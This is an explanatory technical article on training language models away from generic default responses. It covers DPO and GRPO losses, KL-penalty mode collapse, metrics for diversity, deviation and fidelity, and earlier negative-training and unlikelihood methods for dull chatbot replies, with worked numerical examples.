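# Generic responses as negative examples in preference and reinforcement training

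## Language models' default answers and how preference training works

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. These assistants tend to have a default way of answering. When asked for a short story several times, an assistant produces similar plots and reuses the same few first names. It also answers requests for advice in the same courteous, balanced tone, whoever is asking. One remedy is to put these default answers back into training as examples to avoid, either as the losing response in a comparison between two or as outputs that lower the model's reward. How well this works depends on how the training methods use losing examples.

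Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ and generates a response by sampling at random from those probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) accordingly treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words and word fragments). In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, this distribution is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Because the probabilities always sum to one, training can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

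### A generic answer and a specific one

Suppose a user wants help thanking a neighbour, Ruth, who looked after the user's dog Biscuit for a week. With no further guidance, a model might well produce something like this:

> Dear Ruth, thank you so much for taking such wonderful care of Biscuit! Your kindness truly means the world to us, and we feel so lucky to have you as a neighbour.

A friend with a pen might have written this instead:

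> Ruth, Biscuit came home fatter and has spent two days staring at your fence. Thank you. I owe you a week of something, ideally not cats.

Both notes are invented examples. The first would work just as well for a parrot, a house plant or a spare key if the names were changed, while the second fits only one dog and one fence. However, the user never supplied the second note's specific details, and if Biscuit has shown no interest in the fence, they make it worse than the first.

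The default distribution is the range of responses a model gives, with their probabilities, when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular voice, person or variety. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) defines "default behavior" almost the same way, as what a model produces on a neutrally framed prompt with no stated perspective and no earlier conversation. A generic response is one that is both likely under the default distribution and equally suited to many prompts, speakers or users. "Paris" is an extremely likely answer to a question about the capital of France, but it isn't generic because it fits few other questions. A negative anchor is a generic or default response that training pushes the policy away from.

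People often treat "most likely", "typical" and "dull" as the same description of a generic response. Imagine that writing the note to Ruth involves a hundred independent choices, each with a common option at 60% and a rarer one at 40%. The most likely note takes the common option every time, but its probability is only about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, so ordinary sampling will almost certainly never produce it. A typical sampled note contains around forty of the rarer choices. Dullness is a reader's judgment and has no fixed relation to how likely or typical a note is. The method of collecting negative examples therefore matters. Always taking the most likely next token gives something close to the most likely response, ordinary sampling gives typical responses, and identifying dull ones requires a reader or a model standing in for one.

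### Imitation, preferences and the KL penalty

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and trains the model, or policy $\pi$, to make those responses more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y^{\star} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y^{\star}$ is the response to imitate. If each prompt has one such response and nothing limits the policy, the minimum puts all the probability on that response. SFT has no way to mark a generic response as one to avoid, so it can lower that response's probability only indirectly, by making other responses more probable.

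Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, with one response chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before proposing a replacement. In RLHF, people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred.

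Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with high reward. Left to itself it goes too far: if one response has the highest score, the best policy for reward alone writes that response and nothing else. The standard correction keeps a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model (generally the one that SFT produced), and charges the policy for moving away from it:

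$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the responses the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

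This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. In words, the best policy is proportional to the reference times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Say the reference makes the generic note to Ruth a hundred times as likely as the specific one. If both earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the odds at a hundred to one, whatever $\beta$ is. To bring them level, the specific note needs an extra reward of $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.46 points. (Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so in their paper a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.)

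### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy, the reference and the pairs. Let $\Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The loss is then

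$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over them. The first logarithm, $\Delta(y_w)$, measures how much the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference, and the second, $\Delta(y_l)$, does the same for the rejected response. The loss depends only on the difference between the two. When training starts, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63.

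Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks further in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. To include a negative anchor in DPO, a developer uses the generic note as $y_l$.

### The GRPO advantage

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works from rewards instead of pairs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gives a compact statement of it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each prompt a recent copy of the policy writes a group of $G$ responses. A reward model or a fixed rule scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

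$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Two brakes apply. The method limits the benefit from changing a response's probability too much in one round, and it subtracts a KL penalty to the reference model, as before.

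Suppose a policy writes four notes to Ruth, and a rule scores each specific note 1 and each generic note 0. If three notes are generic, the specific one has an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each generic one about $-0.58$. If only one is generic, its advantage is about $-1.73$. If all four are generic, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. A penalty on default answers therefore affects GRPO training only when the scores in a group differ, and a policy that has narrowed enough may rarely produce such a group.

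### Where the responses come from

GRPO always uses the model's own recent responses as negatives, while DPO can use responses from any source. Responses sampled from the model now in training are called on-policy, and those from another source, such as a person, another model or an older checkpoint (a saved state of the model), are called off-policy. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), separates this from the distinction between online and offline training, which concerns whether fresh data keep arriving or the dataset is fixed. Definitions of on-policy data vary slightly. The survey counts replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.

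A response's starting probability depends a good deal on its source. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from a public preference dataset and compared each starting model's own responses with the ones already in the dataset. The model's own response had the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. So when a person's note is preferred over the model's own, the rejected note will usually start with a much higher probability than the preferred one.

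Much of the literature uses "anchor" for something that holds the policy near its starting point, whereas a negative anchor pushes it away from particular responses. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes anchoring the policy to the reference model, with $\beta$ as the strength of the anchor, and *ADPO* (2025) compares a fixed reference anchor with one that moves every five epochs (passes through the data). One training run can easily use both kinds of anchor, and they work against each other because the reference model is often the same model whose default answers serve as negatives.

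### Why post-training narrows the defaults

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show that under common settings the objective itself has a narrow solution, so even perfect optimisation would produce little variety. This challenges the usual view, which Rafailov and colleagues gave in 2023, that the KL penalty keeps the policy's output varied and stops it collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The result follows from the formula for the best policy. If two responses are equally probable under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001 (a commonly used value, they say) make the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. If their rewards are equal, the best policy keeps their reference odds, so a good answer that is rare under the reference stays rare.

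The first version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) includes a very small test of this. The researchers trained a model to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already favoured. This is worse than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should leave the odds unchanged. Equal rewards also can't explain the runs that settled on 2, so some of the collapse presumably comes from chance drift during training.

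GX-Chen and colleagues find that switching between forward and reverse KL divergence in the penalty does not by itself restore variety. The strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities matter more. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the intuition behind the common hope that a different KL term would help. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which tends to spread probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which can settle on a single good region.

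The objective explains only part of the narrowing, because much of it can happen before any training on preferences or rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints, through three parallel lines of post-training. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

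| Line of post-training | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning traces from two teacher models) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (data from many sources) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

All figures are shares of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. Think and Instruct went through the same three stages but lost variety at different ones, which suggests that the data caused the difference. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the loss came from using two teachers whose answers resemble each other. They did not vary the number of teachers directly, and the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. RL-Zero keeps more variety, but its accuracy on a set of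 school mathematics problems is only 50% to 61%, against 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer ways to answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. They still found 83% of the drop on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% of it on one coding test. Story writing has no correct answers, and its results are closest to what readers complain about. The Think model's stories became more alike in meaning, with semantic variety falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even as their variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model chose them over the base model's stories in over 97% of comparisons.

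Narrowing also occurs outside prose. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shopping agent that always buys a laptop charger through one brand's page and has no other route when that page is blocked.

A narrow default would matter less if users could always ask for something else, so Dierking and colleagues tested whether they can. They trained models from three families on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each of the two answers expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism against collectivism. The training favoured one side. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This concentration of responses on one perspective in ordinary use is called default collapse.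 With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to, and worse at recognising which answer belonged to it. DPO and RLHF also caused both the collapse and this decline, more strongly as the KL penalty weakened.

The training signal in these experiments was far more one-sided than any a commercial assistant gets, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over, but the separation between the two failures probably does. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models just to recognise which answer matched which side, the models' ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while their default changed little. A model can keep a strong default and still depart from it when asked, much as an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

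## Diversity, deviation and fidelity

People who train a model away from its default answers want different results. A novelist may want ten different openings, while a game studio may want one character whose voice stays consistent. A training run can succeed for the novelist and fail for the studio, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes.

Diversity is how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other. Deviation is how much they differ from a fixed set of default responses. Fidelity is how closely they match an intended target, such as an author, a character or a user. Quality is how well each response does what the prompt asked.

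Diversity is a property of a set of responses, not of a single response. For *NoveltyBench*, a test of variety in model output, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Five of its rolls were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Each roll is valid on its own, but together they look suspicious because they all fall between 13 and 17.

### Formulas for diversity and deviation

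Both measures need a distance $d(y, y')$ between two texts, usually the cosine distance between their embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

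Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, an experiment in which one model learns to write hints for another, use this distance for both measures. For $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, diversity is the mean pairwise distance:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Deviation compares the same responses with $m$ default responses $z_1, \dots, z_m$, collected before training:

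$$\mathrm{Dev} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{m} d(y_i, z_k)$$

Fidelity can be measured the same way as deviation, using samples of the target instead of the defaults, with a lower number being better. Quality needs a score from a reader or a judge model.

Because the deviation formula averages distances, it can miss a response that copies one of the model's defaults. Suppose a model has two default answers, at 0 and 6 on a line. A response at 6 repeats one of them, yet its mean distance from the two is 3, the same as for a response halfway between them. The distance to the nearest default is 0 for the copy and 3 for the other response. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define novelty by the distance to the nearest default. Albalak and colleagues train with the mean distance but switch to the nearest when they evaluate.

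### Three sets of answers on a line

In this example, a single default is at 0, the target is at 3, and distance is measured along the line. The mean miss is the average distance from the target.

| Set | Responses | Deviation | Mean pairwise distance | Mean miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

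Set A is furthest from the default and has no diversity. Set B is the most diverse, but it misses the target by 3 on average, the same as the default, because it is still centered on 0. Set C is second on both deviation and diversity, and it is the only set near the target.

A reward for distance from 0 would put set A first, and would rank four responses at 50 even higher. It would also score −3 and 3 equally, although one is the target and the other is 6 away from it. A line has only two directions, but an embedding can have thousands. A negative example shows only what to avoid, so the direction has to come from something else, such as the chosen response in a preference pair or a separate term in the reward.

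Treating the target as one point is a simplification, since no author writes the same sentence every time. If the author's own sentences fall at 2, 3, 3 and 4, a model that always answers 3 has a mean miss of 0 and scores better than set C, even though set C reproduces the author's range exactly. A fair test of fidelity to a person therefore has to check both that each response is close to something the person would write and that the whole set varies as much as the person's writing does.

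The outcomes don't always improve together in real models, too. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of getting more varied answers without further training, and had a judge model score the results from 1 to 5. The figures are averages over three models and four datasets.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Verbalized sampling (the model lists several answers at once, each with a probability) | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
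| Rotating among ten optimised sets of standing instructions | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Verbalized sampling produced the answers furthest from the defaults, but they varied less than those from the rotating instructions. Their quality score also fell below 3, the score for a competent, on-task response in the scoring guide.

### Counting different answers

Mean pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model has two equally common and completely different answers, two random draws differ 50% of the time. With four such answers they differ 75% of the time, and with eight, 87.5%, so each doubling of the number of answers adds less to the score.

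The Vendi score would give 2, 4 and 8 in these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted it, in *The Vendi Score*, from the way ecologists count species. It is calculated from the similarity of every pair of responses and measures how evenly their variation is spread across separate directions. This gives an effective number of different responses, which is 1 if all are identical and $n$ if $n$ responses have nothing in common. Partial similarity gives values in between, so two responses with a similarity of 0.7 count as about 1.5. The score does not measure the quality of the responses, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does.

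NoveltyBench's distinct count is the number of groups a classifier forms when it puts equivalent responses together. Two responses are different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count once. The classifier compares each new response with a random member of each existing group, and the response joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled by hand. They report its accuracy on 100 further pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. At either rate it gets at least one pair in five wrong, so the count is rough.

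A weak model can also produce a high count of distinct answers. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the test, averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, against 2.88 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a utility score out of 10, which adds up the quality of each new kind of answer and gives later answers less weight, since a user may stop asking. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81 and GPT-4o scored 3.27.

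### Hard cases

A model that answers every request for a bedtime story with the same tale of a tax inspector who befriends a heron has high deviation, zero diversity and a distinct count of 1. That may be fine for a parent who asks once, but for one who asks every night, that story has become the new default. The deviation score won't show this, because it compares answers with a fixed set of old defaults. Albalak and colleagues kept their set fixed so that they could compare methods fairly, and they suggest that future work measure a model against everything it has already produced. An easier check is to collect a new set of default answers after training.

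A caricature can look like a faithful portrayal. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of language models simulating people, describes a caricature as exaggerating a subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. For example, the script for a ship's cook might make him gruff and have him mention the sea now and then. A model that has him growl about the tides in every reply gives these traits a strength of 5 when the target is 3. It scores better on deviation than a faithful portrayal would, and readers who have to guess the character will identify him more easily than they would from the script. To catch this, a test has to measure how strong each trait is, for instance by counting how often the cook mentions the sea in the script and in the model's replies. Being recognisable is not a fault in itself, and *CoMPosT* accepts that a persona may properly change an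 answer.

Fluent nonsense, such as "The committee of Tuesdays has ripened, and so must your invoice," is grammatical and far from any default response, and twenty more sentences like it could be far from each other. Only a quality measure can rule it out, and an average quality score may not be enough. If half of a model's answers are dull but sound and the other half are nonsense, the dull half can keep the average quality high while the nonsense supplies the diversity. Albalak and colleagues deal with this by discarding every response that falls below a threshold for quality or deviation, then measuring the spread of the rest. Model judges may also confuse quality with diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that on some judged measures of diversity, low-quality text often gets a lower rating, so those scores partly measure quality.

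Sometimes the generic answer is correct. If a user writes that their chest hurts and their left arm has gone numb, "Call an ambulance now" is the right reply, even though it is very likely and would suit many other prompts. On the line, this moves the target to 0, where deviation and mean miss are equal and any step away from the default is a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a less clear case, the best car to buy in 2023. GPT-4o kept recommending the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people named eight different cars. Each person would probably repeat their own answer if asked again, so it is unclear whether a model should behave like one of them or like all eight. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) points out that earlier studies often apply one idea of diversity to every task, which would treat the die, the car and the ambulance alike.

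### What automatic measures miss

Embedding distances are hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined an influential claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers. The typical cosine similarity was about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt, different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, a level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's own same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

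This matters for deviation because Albalak and colleagues took their distance threshold of 0.2 from the same 0.8 figure. They used a different embedding model, so the percentages don't carry over exactly, but a threshold like this could reject a new idea just because it shares a topic with the old ones.

Distance between responses can also grow without new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, then asked again with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Within each model, a measure closely related to the Vendi score rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by another model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. This count is also uncertain because the labelling model couldn't classify many of the poetic responses. In mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that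 cosine distance and other common measures did not reliably detect different approaches to a problem beyond coarse surface differences, and that changing the embedding model did not help.

Length and format also add to the distance. Albalak and colleagues trained two models directly with a reward for deviation, and their deviation scores were almost the same, at 25.6 and 24.7 out of 100. One model wrote answers of about 23 tokens with hardly any formatting, while the other averaged 410 tokens and put lists in 86% of its answers. The starting model's answers averaged 261 tokens. Measures based on counting different word sequences, by contrast, understate the diversity of long answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains that a longer text reuses more of its vocabulary and so looks less diverse even when its content is varied. Differences in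 length between chosen and rejected responses can mislead training in a similar way.

Model judges avoid some of these problems but can favour machine-written prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people from an online writing forum with 100 by five recent models. A group of 115 people and one judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The people's ratings differed clearly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and slightly favoured the machine stories on both. The judge rated the machine stories higher on all 11. It gave every machine story full marks on six qualities, including creativity and originality, so those scores could not distinguish more original machine stories from less original ones. The judge was not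 one of the five models that wrote the stories, which suggests that it favoured a style shared by models more than its own work.

The automatic text measures did no better, and most of their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. But each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, and noise in them would weaken any correlation. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human stories were machine translations, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two groups.

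A judge with this bias may give a model lower scores as its prose becomes more like human writing, so training against default answers would appear to reduce quality. The judge model that favoured the post-trained stories in Karouzos and colleagues' study may have the same bias.

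## Negative training against dull replies in dialogue systems

Around 2015, researchers began building chatbots from neural networks that read a message and wrote a reply one word at a time. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) describes an early one and notes that it was trained to predict the next line of a conversation, whereas people talk to exchange information. These chatbots' replies were often dull. For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on film subtitles. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", but that reply and three other stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's output.

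Choosing the most likely reply can produce a gap like this even when the probabilities are right. Suppose 98% of people asked their age give a number, spread evenly over 70 ages, and 2% say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.4%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply. These chatbots usually looked for the most likely reply with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial replies at each step.

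### Rewarding replies that depend on the message

Li, Galley and colleagues proposed scoring a reply $y$ to a message $x$ by their mutual information, which measures how much more likely the reply becomes once the message is known:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the reply's probability when there is no message at all. A weight $\lambda$ controls the penalty on replies that are likely anyway, so the chatbot picks the reply with the highest value of

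$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

The table applies this to "How old are you?", with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10.

| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability without it | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.02 | 0.01 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Twenty-five | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Five the of twenty | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | −9 | −3 | 3 |

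The dull reply scores highest with no penalty, and the reply that gives the age scores highest with a moderate one. At $\lambda = 1$ gibberish scores highest, because the second term rewards improbable replies and gibberish is more improbable than any sensible reply. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 should in theory prevent this, since the first term lowers a garbled reply's score by more than the second raises it, but Li, Galley and colleagues found that ungrammatical replies were still selected. The table shows how this can happen. If the two probability estimates for a garbled string differ by a factor of a thousand, the string already scores highest at $\lambda = 0.9$.

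They tried two ways to avoid the ungrammatical replies that the penalty produced. One applies the penalty only to the first few words, because these largely determine the rest of the reply and the grammar tended to break down later. The other uses Bayes' theorem to replace the penalty with $\log p(x \mid y)$, the log probability of the message given the reply, which is low for "I don't know" because it could follow almost anything. A second network calculates this value and re-ranks candidate replies from the first. The candidates are mostly grammatical, but re-ranking can't help much if they are all dull. On the subtitles, the number of distinct word pairs per 100 words of output rose from 1.4 to 3.0 with re-ranking and to 6.6 with the early-word penalty. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, also point out the drawback that the method needs extra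 networks and a beam of 200 candidates.

Li, Galley and colleagues used the mutual information objective only when choosing a reply, so that they could adjust $\lambda$ without retraining. The network still gave "I don't know" the same high probability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used a mutual information score as a reward during training. They also penalised any turn that was likely to prompt one of eight hand-listed dull replies from the other speaker. They expected the penalty to affect other dull replies too, because the network would represent them in similar ways.

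### Training on the model's own frequent replies

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used the dull replies themselves as training examples. They considered it too difficult to write an automatic test for a generic reply, so they worked on a narrower problem, a model giving exactly the same reply too often. Starting from a chatbot trained in the ordinary way, their procedure has four steps:

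1. The model replies to a message from the training data, always taking the likeliest next word.
2. The program counts how often that exact reply has appeared in the current batch of 64 messages and the 200 batches before it, about 12,900 replies in all.
3. If the reply's share is above a threshold, one update lowers its log-probability for this message, and another raises the log-probability of the reply a person gave.
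4. If its share is below the threshold, the program moves on without an update.

With a frequency threshold of 1%, a reply becomes a negative example after about 129 appearances. Each case amounts to a preference pair in which the human reply is chosen and the generic reply generated by the current model is rejected. No reference model limits how far training changes the model, but a reply stops being a negative example once its frequency falls below the threshold.

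He and Glass tested this on technical support chats (Ubuntu), transcribed telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). They measured how often a model gave its most common reply, and the entropy of its three-word sequences, which is higher when the model uses a wider and more even range of phrases.

| Measure | Source of replies | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
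| Share of the most common reply | People | 1.1% | 10.0% | 0.47% |
| | Original model | 4.4% | 37.4% | 20% |
| | Mutual information | 4.5% | 23% | 3.6% |
| | Negative training | 1.3% | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Three-word entropy | People | 11.32 | 9.65 | 10.98 |
| | Original model | 5.92 | 2.42 | 4.59 |
| | Mutual information | 5.93 | 6.23 | 9.08 |
| | Negative training | 7.55 | 6.03 | 8.13 |

The threshold was 0.1% for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and 1% for Switchboard. Negative training brought the frequency of the most common reply close to the human level, but entropy stayed well below that of human replies. The models stopped repeating whole replies but still reused phrases. Mutual information gave higher entropy on two of the datasets, although its most common reply was more frequent than with negative training, so each method did best on what it penalised most directly.

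He and Glass also tested a generative adversarial network for comparison, in which a second network learns to tell the model's replies from people's, but it had little effect. They suspect this was because its updates still raised the probability of the model's own replies, though by different amounts.

Negative training also taught the model not to end its replies, because every negative example contained the same end-of-sentence token as every other reply. The model began producing long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass fixed this by cutting the penalty on that token to a tenth, and found that removing the penalty entirely made replies extremely short. Setting the threshold too low also made replies less grammatical.

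He and Glass had four people compare 300 pairs of replies per dataset to check quality. Between 45% and 65% of the comparisons were ties. The raters preferred the negatively trained model by 36.4% to 18.3% on Switchboard and by 21.3% to 14.0% on Ubuntu. The gap on the subtitles, 22.6% to 19.0%, could easily be chance, although He and Glass describe all three results as significant wins. Raters saw only one reply from each model at a time, so they could not notice repetition across replies, which was the problem the training was meant to solve.

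### Penalising words instead of replies

A related method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of individual tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it for models that repeat themselves. At each position $t$, it takes a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of tokens to avoid, such as those already used earlier in the text, and adds this loss to the usual one for imitation:

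$$-\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 0.01, so making a rare token rarer barely reduces the loss. Negative training instead lowers $\log p$ directly, and $\log p$ can keep falling without limit as the token becomes rarer. Neither loss specifies which alternative should receive the freed probability.

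A second version has the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in any repeated phrase. Training with both versions on Wikipedia text reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the method to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They penalised each word according to how much more often the model used it than people did. At the strongest setting, the most common words fell from 49.1% of the output to 39.9%, compared with 40% for people. The rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, compared with 10% for people. Most of the lost share went to moderately common words, which ended up above their human share. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

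When they sampled from the original model instead of taking the most likely word each time, the most common words made up 39.4% of the output and the rarest 10.1%, both close to the human figures. The model's word probabilities were therefore about right in this case, and the overuse of common words came from how the words were chosen, not from the training objective, which Welleck and colleagues blame. However, the sampled replies shared fewer words with the human replies. Sampling helps less with current assistants because, as Karouzos and colleagues found, post-training has narrowed the distribution itself.

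### Replies that could follow anything

Frequency is an imperfect test because a common reply can be specific. "Fine, thanks" is common, but it mostly follows one question. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, instead measured how many different messages a reply follows, using what they call source entropy:

$$H(y) = -\sum_i p(x_i \mid y)\,\log_2 p(x_i \mid y)$$

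The term $p(x_i \mid y)$ is the share of reply $y$'s appearances that come after message $x_i$. A reply that appears once after each of eight different messages scores 3, and one that appears eight times after the same message scores 0.

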